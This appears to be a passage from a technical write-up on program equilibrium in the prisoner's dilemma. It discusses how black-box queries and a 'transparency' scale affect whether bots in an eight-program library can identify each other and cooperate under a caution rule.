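Real queries would be far more informative in such a small library. According to that table, running an unknown program against CooperateBot, DefectBot, JusticeBot, OBot and DBot is enough to identify it. These five runs would provide full transparency, so even a program with a caution of 1 could cooperate. This again depends on the assumption about DupocBot's proofs. Under the opposite assumption, DupocBot and CupodBot make the same moves against all eight programs, so no queries within the library could distinguish them.

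The beliefs also contain more information than the transparency scale measures. The scale measures the information in one random guess drawn from the belief, but a program receives all eight probabilities. Since the actual opponent always has the highest probability, a program that picked the most likely candidate would be right every time, even at a transparency of 0.01. The programs in the experiment don't do this because they have to use the caution rule. The thresholds therefore show how much blurring that rule can withstand, not how many times Ana would have to run Ben's program.

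Outside a fixed library, black-box access has the opposite weakness. Ana's runs give exact answers, but only about the matches she tries, so Ben can write a program with an undetectable deviation. The library of eight offers few opportunities for this. For both players to have undetectable deviations, each belief would have to fit at least two programs, one for each move, so there could be at most four different beliefs. In the experiment, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs at every transparency above zero.
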